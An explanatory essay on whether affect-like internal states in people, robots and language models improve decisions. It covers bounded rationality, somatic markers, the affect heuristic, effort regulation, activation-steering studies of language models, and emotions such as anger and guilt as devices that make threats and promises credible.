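# Affect-like internal states in agent decision making: heuristic, commitment device or noise

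## What an affect-like state is and what would make it useful

An affect-like state is an internal state of an agent that marks situations as good, bad or urgent and changes what the agent chooses. Fear in a person is one example. By this definition, a state that makes a robot more careful when things go badly is another. *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes iCub robots that sense their battery level and, as it falls, cut back some of their activity and move more cautiously. The definition leaves open whether the agent feels the state. The dispute is over whether such states improve an agent's decisions.

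An agent, such as a programmer or a language model that writes software, may spend an hour on a repair and find the tests still failing. It can then continue with the same approach or try another. The decision whether to persist raises nearly every issue in the dispute.

### Agents and their limits

An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it. Russell and Subramanian defined this precisely in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). An agent function maps everything the agent has perceived so far to its next action. A program produces those actions, and the machine that runs it is called the architecture. The distinction matters because a function that seems ideal in theory may be one that no program can compute in time on a real machine.

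The usual ideal is to maximise expected utility. Utility is a number for how much an agent prefers an outcome, and the expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the formula for an act A with possible outcomes o:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Suppose a proper repair is worth 10, a failed one is worth 0, and a clumsy workaround is guaranteed to work but worth only 5. If the current approach to the repair has a 40% chance of working, persisting is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the agent should switch to the workaround. At 60%, persisting is worth 6, so the agent should persist.

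The choice depends on that probability, and working it out takes effort. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out in 1967 that someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* discusses this alongside the work of Herbert Simon, who in 1955 had called for an account of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing power organisms actually have.

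Russell and Subramanian's framework accounts for the time an agent spends thinking. In one of their examples, a deadline falls at random within ten seconds. A rule that needs seven seconds and gives answers of quality 0.7 meets the deadline only 30% of the time, so on its own it is worth 0.21 on average. A rule that needs five seconds and gives answers of quality 0.5 meets the deadline half the time and is worth 0.25, so the faster rule is the better choice even though its answers are worse. They call an agent bounded-optimal when no other program would do better on the same machine, over the range of environments the agent faces.

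An agent can also save effort by storing what it has learned. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, many methods store a value estimate: a prediction of how much reward will follow from a state or an action. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, define the quantity that the agent is trying to predict as the expected sum of future rewards:

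Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here s is the situation, a is the action, each r is a reward, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that usually gives later rewards less weight. In Q-learning, a common method, the agent corrects its estimate after every step by moving it part of the way towards the reward it just got plus the discounted value of the best action now available. An agent with good estimates for "persist" and "switch" only needs to compare the two numbers to choose between them.

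### Affect, valence and appraisal

Researchers often use "affect" as an umbrella term for emotion and mood (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a quality of goodness or badness that a person experiences "with or without consciousness". Valence is the sign and strength of that quality, and arousal is the level of activation that goes with it. Panic and gloom are both negative, but arousal is high in panic and low in gloom. A mood is mild and lasting and need not be about anything, whereas an emotion is stronger and is about something.

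Emotions differ so much that some philosophers doubt they form a single natural kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on emotion contrasts rage, which strongly motivates action, with sadness, which does not. Asking how a good-or-bad signal affects a choice is therefore easier than asking how "emotion" does.

An affect-like state comes from an appraisal, an evaluation of the situation against the agent's goals. A programmer with a release due tonight will appraise a failing test differently from someone tinkering on a Sunday. In the appraisal theories that Moerland and colleagues survey, anger comes from judging that a situation harms one's goals, that somebody else is responsible, and that one has some power to respond.

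An affect-like state is also different from a value estimate, though one may feed the other. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, points out that valence occurs at a particular time. When you stub your toe, the pain starts, peaks and fades, while your belief that toe-stubbing hurts stays in memory throughout. Valence and value estimates both have a sign and come in degrees, but a value estimate is a stored prediction that can go unused for years.

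The source of the state also matters. Integral affect comes from the options being judged, such as the unease produced by the failing tests. Incidental affect carries over from something unrelated, such as a bad night's sleep or a rude email. People easily mistake incidental affect for integral affect. In experiments that Västfjäll and colleagues review, mood influenced people's judgments until a reminder of its real source, such as rainy weather, led them to discount it.

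Integral affect can hurt a decision as well as help it, and the failing task is an example. Dijkstra and Hong (2019), in *The feeling of throwing good money after bad*, gave 89 students in Hong Kong ten stories about plans that were going badly and asked how they felt and whether they would go on. The worse they felt, the more they leaned towards going on (r = 0.27). In a second study, 60 people recruited online read pairs of stories that differed only in whether the reader had already invested something. One pair was about a dull film on pay TV, with or without the detail that the reader had paid $10.95 for it. When the story included an investment, people felt worse and planned to stay longer. Economists call this the sunk-cost fallacy, since the money is gone either way. The stories were hypothetical, the correlation was modest, and both studies measured feelings without manipulating them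 directly, so they are weak evidence about cause. They still give us reason not to assume that a bad feeling about a plan pushes people to abandon it.

Williams defines functional valence as a state with the causal role of pleasantness or unpleasantness, whether or not it is conscious. Such a state can improve or worsen an agent's decisions either way, so assessing its usefulness doesn't require settling whether the agent feels anything. Researchers disagree about how much of the role of human emotion such a state must play. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that emotions in living things reorganise processing by narrowing attention, speeding up decisions and shifting motivation, and that a system which has merely learned to represent emotion concepts falls short. To count as affect-like, a state only has to mark situations as good, bad or urgent and change the agent's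 choices.

### The test of usefulness

To find out whether such a state is useful, compare an agent that has it with one that lacks it, and give both the same information and the same computing power. Russell and Subramanian's framework says what to compute. Let V(l, M, E) be the utility that results when program l runs on machine M in environment E. Over a range of environments, the value of the program is

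V(l, M) = Σ p(E) × V(l, M, E)

where p(E) is the probability of meeting each environment. The state is useful if the program with it scores higher than the best program without it on the same M. If the uneasy agent can also see an error log that its rival cannot, the log may deserve the credit. And if the state takes computing time to maintain, the rival should get that time for something else, such as a little more planning.

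The score also depends on whose utility it measures. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent, defining the problem its designer wants solved. Using the agent's own goals or the interests of the people it works with instead can change the score. Li and colleagues recount an experiment in which people assembled parts with a robot. When the robot apologised and gave emotional feedback, participants rated it more personable, but the task took significantly longer. That robot only displayed emotion, but an affect-like state that guides an agent's choices could similarly benefit some parties and harm others.

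Whether an affect-like state is useful also depends on the range of situations the agent faces. An agent that drops an approach whenever its unease passes some threshold will occasionally give up a minute before the repair would have worked, but the rule may still be worth having if it saves many more hours on hopeless attempts. A threshold that suits quick repairs may be ruinous if the agent moves on to mathematics, where a good line of attack can look hopeless for days. Claims that affect is "rational" or "irrational" are often hard to assess because they don't specify the range of situations.

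### Reading and steering a language model

It is hard to remove a feeling from a person and leave everything else in place, but researchers can come closer to this in a language model. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Each list is a point in a space where some directions correspond to concepts. To find such a direction, researchers average the activations over text that has some property and subtract the average over text that lacks it. They can then read the direction, by measuring how strongly the activations on new text point along it, or steer the model, by adding or subtracting the direction while the model runs and watching what changes. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a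 Large Language Model*, did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 171 emotion words, using short stories about characters who felt each emotion. They call the directions emotion vectors and the resulting behaviour "functional emotions", without claiming that the model has subjective experience.

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, used the same method to study persistence. They built 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, with only +1 or −1 as feedback. They took paragraphs in which the player had just worked out the rule, and subtracted the activations before the rule-satisfying word from those after it. In Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the resulting direction carried over to competition mathematics, where activation along it dropped sharply right before the model backtracked with a word like "Wait". The model backtracked less often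 when they steered it up along this direction, and more often when they steered it down. They interpret the direction as the model's estimate of whether it is on the right track.

That is about as close as anyone has come to the state in the failing-repair example, but the evidence has limits. Jiang and colleagues studied mainly one model, and they warn that their method of construction may have picked up quirks of the guessing game. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) adds support by finding a confidence direction that also shifts the probability of backtracking. But that direction is almost at right angles to a separate direction for committing to an answer (an average cosine of 0.028, where 1 would mean the same direction), so the decision to persist may not depend on a single number. Williams adds that a cool-headed chess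 player can follow how the game is going without pleasure or displeasure, so a running estimate of success is not yet valence. It still qualifies as affect-like, but it may not be useful, because a model that backtracks less may be saving time or sticking to a mistake.

### What "noise" can mean

People who call affect noise may mean different things, one of which is random variation. Wheeler (2024), in *Supplement to Bounded Rationality*, illustrates it with shots that scatter around a bullseye. A programmer whose unease rises and falls for no reason will quit too early on some days and too late on others, and averaging several judgments would help.

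Averaging does not reduce systematic bias. Someone who is always too hopeful will persist too long every time. Jiang and colleagues produced something like this in a language model. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit", and then told them to use that word when naming variables. The models wrote fewer comments, much as they did under upward steering, while other words had no such effect. The preferred word was irrelevant to the programming task, so this is a fair mechanical counterpart of incidental affect.

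"Noise" can also mean a state that researchers can read but that causes nothing. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) shows that readability is weak evidence of a causal role. The study averaged the static word vectors for each story, which are fixed lists of numbers for each word, with no language model processing the text. These averages picked the right emotion out of twelve for 41–51% of stories, against 8.3% for a uniform guess, although the stories' writer had been told not to name the emotion. The choice of words carried information about the emotion, but nothing was using that information to make decisions.

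Steering is the obvious test of whether a state guides choice, but it is only partial evidence, because a state may have more effect when researchers push on it than when they leave it alone. Williams cites work by Gilg and colleagues (2026) on a direction that tracks which tasks a model prefers. Steering along it changed the choices of one model, Gemma-3-27B, but removing it left the natural choices essentially unchanged, and steering had no effect in a larger Qwen model. Williams concludes that the direction is at most part of the mechanism. A convincing case that a state guides choice needs to show that choices change both when researchers steer the state and when they remove it.

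There are three competing views of what affect is for. The first is that affect is a shortcut, a quick good-or-bad signal that serves an agent better than a calculation it has no time to finish. The best-known version is Antonio Damasio's "somatic markers", which are learned bodily signals. The second is that affect is a commitment device. An agent disposed to anger or loyalty will carry out threats and promises that it would later have reason to drop, so others who can see this disposition will take those threats and promises seriously. The third, sceptical view is that affect is bias or a by-product, and that an agent with the same information and computing power would choose at least as well without it.

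## The case that affect is a shortcut for limited agents

An agent that can attend to only a few things at a time needs a way to select them. On the shortcut view, affect guides much of this selection. Supporters of the view disagree about whether the agent uses affect to switch tasks, discard options, compare them, or set how much effort to spend.

### Emotion as an interrupt

Simon's *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967) responds to the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had pointed out that programs simulating human thought had no emotions and pursued a single goal, whereas people nearly always act from several motives at once. Simon agreed that existing programs had these limits, and tried to show that emotion and multiple motives could be added to such programs.

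Simon treats the brain as a serial processor, which works on a few items at a time and breaks each goal into subgoals. It drops a subgoal when it has achieved it, come close enough, run out of time or run out of methods. He calls the last two "impatience" and "discouragement", but in his theory they are stopping rules that a program can follow without emotion. Other goals wait in a queue. This works if the goals together need only a small share of the agent's time and each one arises early enough. Hunger, for example, has to start while there is still time to find food.

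Some needs are too urgent to wait until an agent finishes its current task. Simon lists sudden events such as a loud noise, bodily needs that are about to become critical, and alarming associations in memory, as in anxiety. To meet these needs, the agent must monitor for them almost continuously and be able to interrupt the task when one arises. Simon identifies emotion with this interrupt system. The interrupt signal replaces the agent's current goal without evaluating any options, and an inborn or learned response takes over, as when a trained soldier hears approaching aircraft.

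An interrupt is worth having if it prevents more harm than its false alarms cause. If a certain noise means danger one time in fifty, it makes sense to stop and look whenever ignoring real danger would do more than fifty times as much harm as stopping. Simon thought the responses were mostly adaptive, but he also noted that a stimulus that is both intense and persistent may keep interrupting the response it set off, so that the agent never gets organised.

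Learning changes how often interrupts happen. A beginner cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to look at the road, while a skilled one can do both. Simon concluded that emotion mainly accompanies urgent needs that arise unexpectedly and in unfamiliar circumstances. He thought this also explains why dealings with other people are so emotional, since people are the most active and unpredictable part of anyone's surroundings. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) placed his theory in a tradition that traces emotion to interruptions and conflicts among goals, and built their own within it.

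### Deciding what to ignore

An interrupt can stop a programmer from working on a hopeless repair, but she still has to decide what to think about next. She knows a vast number of things, almost none of which bear on the failing test. To skip an irrelevant fact, she has to know that it is irrelevant, which seems to require retrieving it first. The philosopher Ronald de Sousa called this "the philosophers' frame problem" in *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987), borrowing the name from a family of problems in artificial intelligence. Majeed, in *What Can Information Encapsulation Tell Us About Emotional Rationality?*, finds three difficulties in it. There may be too many facts to check, too little time to check them, and no end to the inferences one could draw from them. Daniel Dennett illustrated the second difficulty with a story about a robot that goes through everything it knows while a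 bomb ticks.

De Sousa argued that emotions control what stands out. A frightened person thinks about the threat and the exits, and the rest of what she knows stays in the background. He compared this with perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has measured them, because what the person knows doesn't affect how the visual system works. Psychologists call this encapsulation. De Sousa proposed that emotions temporarily imitate it, and so narrow the facts and options that reasoning has to deal with before deliberation even starts.

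Majeed accepts the conclusion but thinks the comparison with perception explains it wrongly. Emotions present things as good or bad, and people attend to whatever looks good or bad at the expense of everything else. That is enough to make some facts stand out, whether or not the emotion is encapsulated, meaning closed off from belief. Encapsulation makes the process faster and less demanding, and stops knowledge from overriding it. The speed helps only in some situations. A hiker who sees a snake may gain from a reaction that bypasses belief, but Dennett's robot needs to consult what it knows about escape routes and bombs. Encapsulation can also do harm, since an encapsulated fear persists after the person has learned that it is groundless.

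It is harder to explain how an emotion picks out the right facts. Fear can direct attention to what matters only if something has already detected what matters, and detecting that was the original problem. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on emotion, de Sousa himself accepts Dylan Evans's argument that the idea, which Evans renamed the "search hypothesis", needs a theory of which mechanisms could pick out the right facts. Others, including Ransom in *Why Emotions Do Not Solve the Frame Problem*, reject the idea outright.

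### How a somatic marker forms and works

Antonio Damasio, a neurologist, proposed such a mechanism after studying patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the part of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets. His 1996 paper, *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, reports that these patients had normal intelligence, memory and language, but made ruinous decisions about work, money and friends and showed little emotion when one would expect it. The best-known patient, Elliot, had a successful career in accounting until surgeons removed his vmPFC. Afterwards he lost his job, lost his savings in a bad business partnership, and his marriage ended (Linquist and Bartol, *Two Myths About Somatic Markers*). Damasio inferred that losing emotion had impaired the patients' decisions.

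Suppose a woman goes into business with a charming acquaintance who promises quick returns, and she loses her savings. The loss makes her feel sick. In Damasio's theory, her vmPFC now stores only a link between offers of that kind and that bodily state. Other parts of her brain store the facts about the deal, and her body can produce the sick feeling again when prompted.

Years later, another charming acquaintance makes her a similar offer. She recalls the relevant facts, and at almost the same moment the link activates brain regions involved in emotion, including the amygdala. The signal can then take either of two routes. In the "body loop", her gut, heart and skin change, and the brain regions that monitor the body register the change. In the "as-if" loop, those monitoring regions adopt the same pattern directly, without any change in the body. Damasio thinks the body loop evolved first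 and that people may now use it less than the as-if loop. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006), in *The somatic marker hypothesis*, compare the as-if loop to the predictions the brain makes when it controls movement, so that it doesn't have to wait for feedback from the muscles.

The bodily pattern, real or simulated, now accompanies the thought of accepting the offer and marks that option as bad. The feeling works as an alarm if she notices it, and it can still bias her thinking if she doesn't, for instance through the release of dopamine. She can therefore reject the offer almost at once and save careful cost-benefit reasoning for the remaining options. Damasio adds that markers strengthen attention and working memory, which would help her keep a distant consequence in mind.

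The marker narrows the options, as in de Sousa's theory, but in Damasio's theory experience explains why it discards one option and keeps another. Damasio's theory mainly covers complex situations that people have to learn about, especially social ones. Simon had counted reactions to a bang or a flash of light among his interrupts, but Damasio assigns them to a simpler pathway that can bypass the cortex.

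Damasio says that without markers, all of a person's options come to look much alike, so she has to reason through every one, slowly and with many mistakes. He also says that such patients can be random and impulsive. Linquist and Bartol point out that this is a different failure, since an impulsive person still decides quickly but less accurately. They count at least 38 versions of the hypothesis in the writings of Damasio and his colleagues, which differ on whether markers are necessary or merely helpful, whether they improve speed or accuracy, and at which stage of a decision they act.

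The stage at which affect enters a decision matters a good deal for the shortcut view. Linquist and Bartol argue that Damasio's own evidence suggests a role at the start or end of decision making, either in alerting a person that a decision is due or in moving her to carry it out. They imagine a girl whose mother scolds her for chasing a ball into the road. The next time a ball rolls away, a marker makes her stop playing and attend to the traffic. The marker works like Simon's interrupt and doesn't prune her options. Most of the experimental support for the hypothesis comes from the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game with two winning and two losing decks, and Linquist and Bartol say its results can't be used to distinguish between these versions of it.

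### One feeling in place of many facts

In *The affect heuristic*, the psychologist Paul Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007) explain ordinary judgments using Damasio's idea that experience attaches good and bad feelings to mental images. They propose that when people judge something, they consult an "affect pool" containing all the positive and negative tags they associate with it, and use the overall impression instead of a list of pros and cons. On this account, affect mostly ranks options. It puts very different things on a single scale, so a person can compare a job with a short commute to one with a better salary without working out how much money each minute is worth.

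If a programmer uses her liking for a software library as a shortcut for judging both its risks and its benefits, the libraries she likes will seem both safe and useful, even if risk and usefulness have little to do with each other. People do judge hazards this way, rating the ones they think beneficial as less risky. The shortcut view predicts that this pattern will be stronger when an agent has less time for analysis, and *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits* (Finucane et al., 2000) found that it grew stronger under time pressure.

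The ranking can also be wrong in a way that is easy to measure. Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate, from 0 to 20, a gamble with a 7 in 36 chance of winning $9. The average rating was 9.4. When they added a five-cent loss for the other 29 outcomes, making the gamble strictly worse, the average rose to 14.9. They then offered 96 students a choice between a certain $2 and one of the two gambles. A third of those offered the original gamble took it, compared with 61% of those offered the version with the loss. The original gamble is worth $1.75 on average and the other $1.71, so taking the $2 paid more on average in both cases.

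Their explanation is that nine dollars is neither obviously good nor obviously bad on its own, but looks very good next to a loss of five cents. The feeling depends on how easy the prize is to evaluate as well as on how much it is worth. Slovic and colleagues originally explained the result without mentioning affect, so the result illustrates the heuristic more than it proves it. Even so, a quick, usable affective impression can still rank two simple options in the wrong order.

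### Feelings about speed

Simon used impatience and discouragement as names for stopping rules. The psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier proposed that feelings themselves help regulate effort. *Cybernetic Control Processes and the Self-Regulation of Behavior* summarises their theory, which has two kinds of feedback process. One works like a thermostat and reduces the gap between where a person is and where she wants to be. The other monitors how fast the gap is closing and produces affect by comparing that rate, v, with the rate she wants, v*. Affect is positive when v is greater than v* and negative when v is smaller.

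Say the programmer starts the day with 40 failing tests and wants to fix ten an hour. In the first hour she fixes 15, and she feels good although 25 are left. In the second she fixes only two, and she feels bad although she is closer to finishing, because she is working far more slowly than she wanted. The theory also applies to avoiding something. A person feels relief when getting away from a threat fast enough, and fear when getting away too slowly.

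The less obvious prediction is that people reduce their effort when they feel good. If progress is faster than it needs to be, an agent with other goals can sensibly shift some of its effort to them. *How Positive Affect Modulates Proactive Control* reports that people in a calm, pleasant mood made less use of advance cues in a task, and suggests that they were putting in less sustained preparation, which may fit this prediction. But a pleasant mood with high arousal seemed to have the opposite effect, so valence alone doesn't determine how much effort people make.

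It is less clear what a bad feeling should do. If the feedback loop simply corrects slow progress, a bad feeling should make a person try harder. This would fit Dijkstra and Hong's finding that people who felt worse about a failing plan leaned slightly more towards continuing with it. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, instead read Carver and Scheier as saying that frustration signals that an approach isn't working and discouragement draws effort away from goals that are probably out of reach. Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that similar states could help a language model decide how much computation to use on a task, because moods respond to context in ways that fixed rules don't.

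*Grounding Context in Embodied Cognitive Robotics* proposes a third policy, for robots. The robot compares how fast its prediction errors are shrinking with how fast it expected them to shrink. Faster progress than expected counts as a positive emotion and keeps the robot on its task, while slower progress can lead it to switch to another. *Mastering uncertainty* uses the same comparison to explain why people enjoy doing better than they expected in video games. The robot's rule and Carver and Scheier's can both hold, since an agent can stay with a task while putting less effort into it. But the signal shows only that progress is too slow. To decide between trying harder, changing the method and giving up, the agent also needs some idea of whether more effort would help.

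### What pruning saves and what it costs

Pruning is the easiest of these jobs to put a price on. Suppose a repair takes four decisions in a row, with ten options for each. There are 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 possible plans. A marker that keeps three options at each step leaves 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. If it keeps the right option 95% of the time at each step, and its mistakes are independent, the best plan survives with probability 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. (If the mistakes tend to come together, the chance is somewhat higher, up to 0.95.)

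Let c be the cost of checking one plan, and let L be the average loss when the marker has thrown out the best plan and the agent has to settle for the best of the other 81. Pruning saves 9,919 checks and risks losing L about 18.5% of the time. It is worthwhile if

9,919 × c > 0.1855 × L

which means that c must be more than about L/53,000. If a second-best plan costs the programmer ten extra hours on average, pruning pays when a check takes longer than about 0.7 seconds. A person can hardly assess a four-step plan that fast, so she should prune. A computer that checks a thousand plans a second would get through all 10,000 in ten seconds, and for it the marker would be a bad bargain.

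Marking options also takes time, because the agent has to assess ten at the first step, 30 at the second, 90 at the third and 270 at the fourth, or 400 in all. If marking an option takes a tenth as long as checking a plan, this adds the time of 40 checks, which is small compared with the time saved. If marking takes as long as checking, the 400 marks take longer than the 81 checks that follow, but the total is still far below 10,000 checks.

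Exhaustive search is an unfair comparison when time is short, because the agent can't finish it. In Russell and Subramanian's framework, the right comparison is with another program that has the same computing time. With time for 81 checks, an agent that picks plans at random has a 0.81% chance of including the best one, compared with 81% for the agent with the marker. The random agent would need to check about 8,100 plans to match that. The shortcut view is most convincing in this comparison. But a better alternative to random choice would use stored value estimates to choose which plans to check, and it isn't obvious what affect adds to that.

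### When the surroundings change

In Damasio's theory, the marker reflects what happened to a person in similar situations, so there is no reason to expect it to stay 95% accurate once the situations change. If the programmer moves to a codebase where the habits that used to cause trouble are harmless, her unease will lead her to discard good options. With L still at ten hours, the calculation changes as follows.

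| Right option kept at each step | Best plan survives all four steps | Pruning beats a full search if one check takes more than |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81% | 0.7 seconds |
| 80% | 41% | 2.1 seconds |
| 50% | 6% | 3.4 seconds |
| 30% | 0.8% | 3.6 seconds |

At 30% the marker does no better than keeping three options out of ten at random, and below that it does worse. The last column probably understates the damage because it holds L fixed. A working marker keeps other good plans even when it discards the best one. If the marker has learned the wrong associations, all 81 plans it keeps may be poor, and L could then be far more than ten hours.

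The marker's value depends on how often the agent meets each kind of situation. Suppose a check takes one second, so that pruning saves about 2.8 hours per decision. In familiar surroundings, the expected loss is 1.9 hours, for a net gain of 0.9 hours. If accuracy falls to 50% per step in unfamiliar surroundings, the expected loss is 9.4 hours, for a net loss of 6.6 hours. The marker is then worth having only if at least 88% of decisions take place in familiar surroundings.

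An agent could limit the damage by updating its markers quickly, but human feelings can lag behind the facts. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people learned Chinese characters paired with pleasant or unpleasant English meanings, and later preferred the pleasant ones 70% of the time. The experimenters then told them that the characters really had neutral meanings, such as "desk" and "linen". People learned the new meanings, but their preferences stayed the same. This is the drawback Majeed saw in encapsulation. It did no harm in the experiment, but it harms a person who keeps avoiding a sound business partner because of an old loss.

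Interrupts and markers also help most in different situations. Simon expected emotion to be most frequent in unfamiliar circumstances, where a quick change of goal may be valuable even if the agent doesn't know what to do next. Learned markers are least reliable in those circumstances. A strong feeling in a new situation may therefore be a good reason to stop and look around, but a poor guide to which options to discard.

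An agent that can't tell whether its surroundings have changed can also prune less. Keeping five options per step leaves 625 plans and still avoids 94% of the checks. Suppose this raises the marker's accuracy from 95% to 99% per step in familiar surroundings and from 50% to 70% in unfamiliar ones. With the same one-second checks and ten-hour loss, the agent gains 2.2 hours per familiar decision and loses 5.0 hours per unfamiliar one. The marker is then worth having if at least 69% of decisions are familiar, compared with 88% for the stricter marker.

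## The case that emotions make threats and promises credible

An agent that could check 10,000 plans in an instant would need few of these shortcuts, but it might still be unable to make a threat that anyone believed. If carrying out the threat would leave it worse off, and everyone knows it will choose its best move afresh when the time comes, everyone can predict that it will back down. More computing power would only help it see sooner that backing down is the better choice. Economists call this a commitment problem, and some think that anger, guilt and sympathy help people solve it.

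### Why calculating agents can't threaten or promise

In *Credible Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) study the problem with a two-player game. The first player can share, which gives her $7 and the second player $13, or grab. If she grabs, the second player can accept, which leaves her with $17 and him with $3, or punish, which leaves both with nothing.

If both players care only about money, we can predict their choices by working backward from the last move. After a grab, the second player accepts, because he gets $3 if he accepts and nothing if he punishes. The first player foresees this, so she grabs and gets $17 instead of $7. The second player may have warned her that he would punish a grab, but the warning doesn't change the payoffs, so she ignores it. If she had believed him, he would have ended up with $13 instead of $3.

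Promises have the same problem. Ridley (1996), in *Virtue is a grace*, retells the economist Thomas Schelling's story about a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to let his victim go. She promises not to go to the police, and would gladly bind herself to silence if she could, but they both know that once she is free she will have no reason to keep quiet.

Ridley borrows a more ordinary case from another economist, Robert Frank. Two friends are thinking of opening a restaurant, where one will cook and the other will keep the books. Each could easily cheat the other. Suppose each earns 4 if both are honest and 2 if both cheat, but if only one cheats, the cheat earns 6 and the honest partner gets 0. Each friend then earns 2 more by cheating, whatever the other does. Two calculating friends would both cheat, or they would foresee this and never open the restaurant. Game theorists call this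 situation a prisoner's dilemma.

### Tying one's own hands

Schelling's remedy was to give up some freedom on purpose. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) illustrates this with a general who burns the bridges behind his army to convince the enemy that he will never retreat. In the kidnapping story, Schelling suggested that the victim confess to a terrible crime of her own, so that the kidnapper could expose her if she talked. Ridley objects that few victims have anything that bad to confess.

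The second player in the grabbing game could deposit $4 with a lawyer and instruct the lawyer to keep it if he ever accepts a grab. Accepting would then leave him $1 out of pocket, while punishing would cost him nothing, so the first player has good reason to believe that he will punish. She shares, and he gets his deposit back along with his $13.

People cannot always commit themselves by hiring lawyers or burning bridges. Fessler and Quintelier, in *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, quote a list in which Schelling put feelings alongside lawsuits and public statements as ways to commit: "Emotionally, one becomes obsessed." Jack Hirshleifer made this idea central to his argument in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987). An angry man does not need to put down a deposit that he would lose by backing down, because letting the offence pass would itself feel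 like a loss. The emotion must depend on what the other person does, because a man who would burn his neighbour's barn in any case gives the neighbour no reason to behave well.

Frank gives the example of a stolen briefcase in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). Jones owns a $200 briefcase that Smith wants. If Smith steals it and Jones presses charges, Jones will get it back, but the day in court will cost him $300 in earnings. A calculating Jones would let the matter drop, and if Smith knows this, he can steal the briefcase safely. But if Smith knows that Jones would be too outraged to care about a day's pay, he leaves the briefcase alone, and Jones never has to go to court.

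Outrage can pay even if it deters only some thieves. Suppose three thieves would each rob a calm owner, who would lose $600 in all. If outrage deters one of them, an angry owner is robbed twice, goes to court both times, and also loses $600 in all. He loses less than the calm owner if outrage deters more than one thief in three.

Anger looks less beneficial overall when it provokes more anger. Frank opens his book with the feud between the Hatfields and the McCoys, in which one act of revenge led to another. An accident can also provoke anger. *Explaining Tastes*, the teaching notes for a chapter of Frank's economics textbook, considers a national leader with a known taste for retaliation. Other countries are less likely to attack, but the leader may retaliate after an attack that nobody intended, with very damaging results.

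A 1989 review in The New York Review of Books complained that Frank never settles on a meaning for "rational". Sometimes he accepts that only selfish calculation is rational and favours irrationality, and sometimes he says that it is rational to have irrational responses. It would be clearer to score Jones's act and his disposition separately. Going to court leaves Jones $100 worse off than doing nothing, but being the sort of man who would go to court may save him far more. Russell and Subramanian's measure, which scores the whole program, would count the thefts that this disposition prevents.

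### A model of anger, and a test of it

Dufwenberg and colleagues put anger into the grabbing game in two steps. They define a player's frustration as the gap between what he expected and the best he can still get:

F = max(0, expected payoff − best payoff still available)

He then chooses as if the other player's money counted against his own:

u = own money − θ × F × other player's money

Here θ measures how strongly frustration makes him want to hurt the person who caused it.

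Suppose the second player expected the first to share, and so expected $13. After a grab he can get at most $3, so F is 10. Accepting is worth 3 − θ × 10 × 17, or 3 − 170θ, and punishing is worth 0. He punishes if θ is greater than 3/170, or about 0.018. Even a slight tendency to anger is enough, because he gives up only $3 to deprive her of $17, or about 18 cents for each dollar she loses.

If he expected her to grab all along, he expected only $3. He can still get $3, so his frustration is zero and he accepts, however large θ is. The game therefore has two stable outcomes. She may share because he expects it and would punish a grab, or she may grab because he expects that and would accept it.

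A spoken threat can move the players from one outcome to the other. If he says he will punish a grab and thinks she believes him, he expects her to share. If she then grabbed, he would be frustrated and want to punish her. Making the threat therefore helps make it true, which can't happen in the standard game, where words don't change the payoffs.

Dufwenberg and colleagues tested the model on 294 people, who played 20 rounds for real money with changing partners. In half the sessions, the second player could send the first a message. Allowing messages raised the rate of sharing from 41% to 58%. In the simple form of the game, first players shared after 66% of threats and 46% of other messages. When first players grabbed, second players who had made a threat punished them 43% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had sent another kind of message.

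People chose whether to threaten, so those who did may already have been more willing to punish. Threats still predicted punishment after adjusting for differences between individuals, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. But the researchers didn't vary how angry anyone was, and someone who dislikes going back on her word would behave in much the same way.

First players also seem to have overestimated the chance of punishment. With the payoffs above, grabbing earns more on average than not grabbing unless that chance is more than 10/17, or 59%. (In the five versions played, this threshold ranged from 53% to 67%.) First players who could receive messages estimated the chance at 60% on average, while second players planned to punish only 45% of the time. If others overestimate a disposition this much, it can deter them even if it isn't very reliable.

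In an experiment that Reed and DeScioli describe, people proposed how to split a dollar with a partner who could reject the offer and leave both with nothing. They first saw a written demand and a short video of the partner, who was played by an actress. When she demanded 70%, people offered more if she looked angry than if she looked neutral. When she demanded 50%, which people would have believed anyway, her expression made no difference. This is consistent with the idea that anger makes doubtful threats more believable, although the actress's success also suggests that people can fake anger.

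### Guilt, sympathy and the choice of partners

Guilt can make a promise credible, much as anger makes a threat credible. In the restaurant, a partner who cheats an honest friend gains 2, so she will stay honest if the guilt she would feel outweighs that gain. Sympathy can also keep her honest. Cheating costs the friend 4, so she will not cheat if she cares about the friend's earnings more than half as much as her own.

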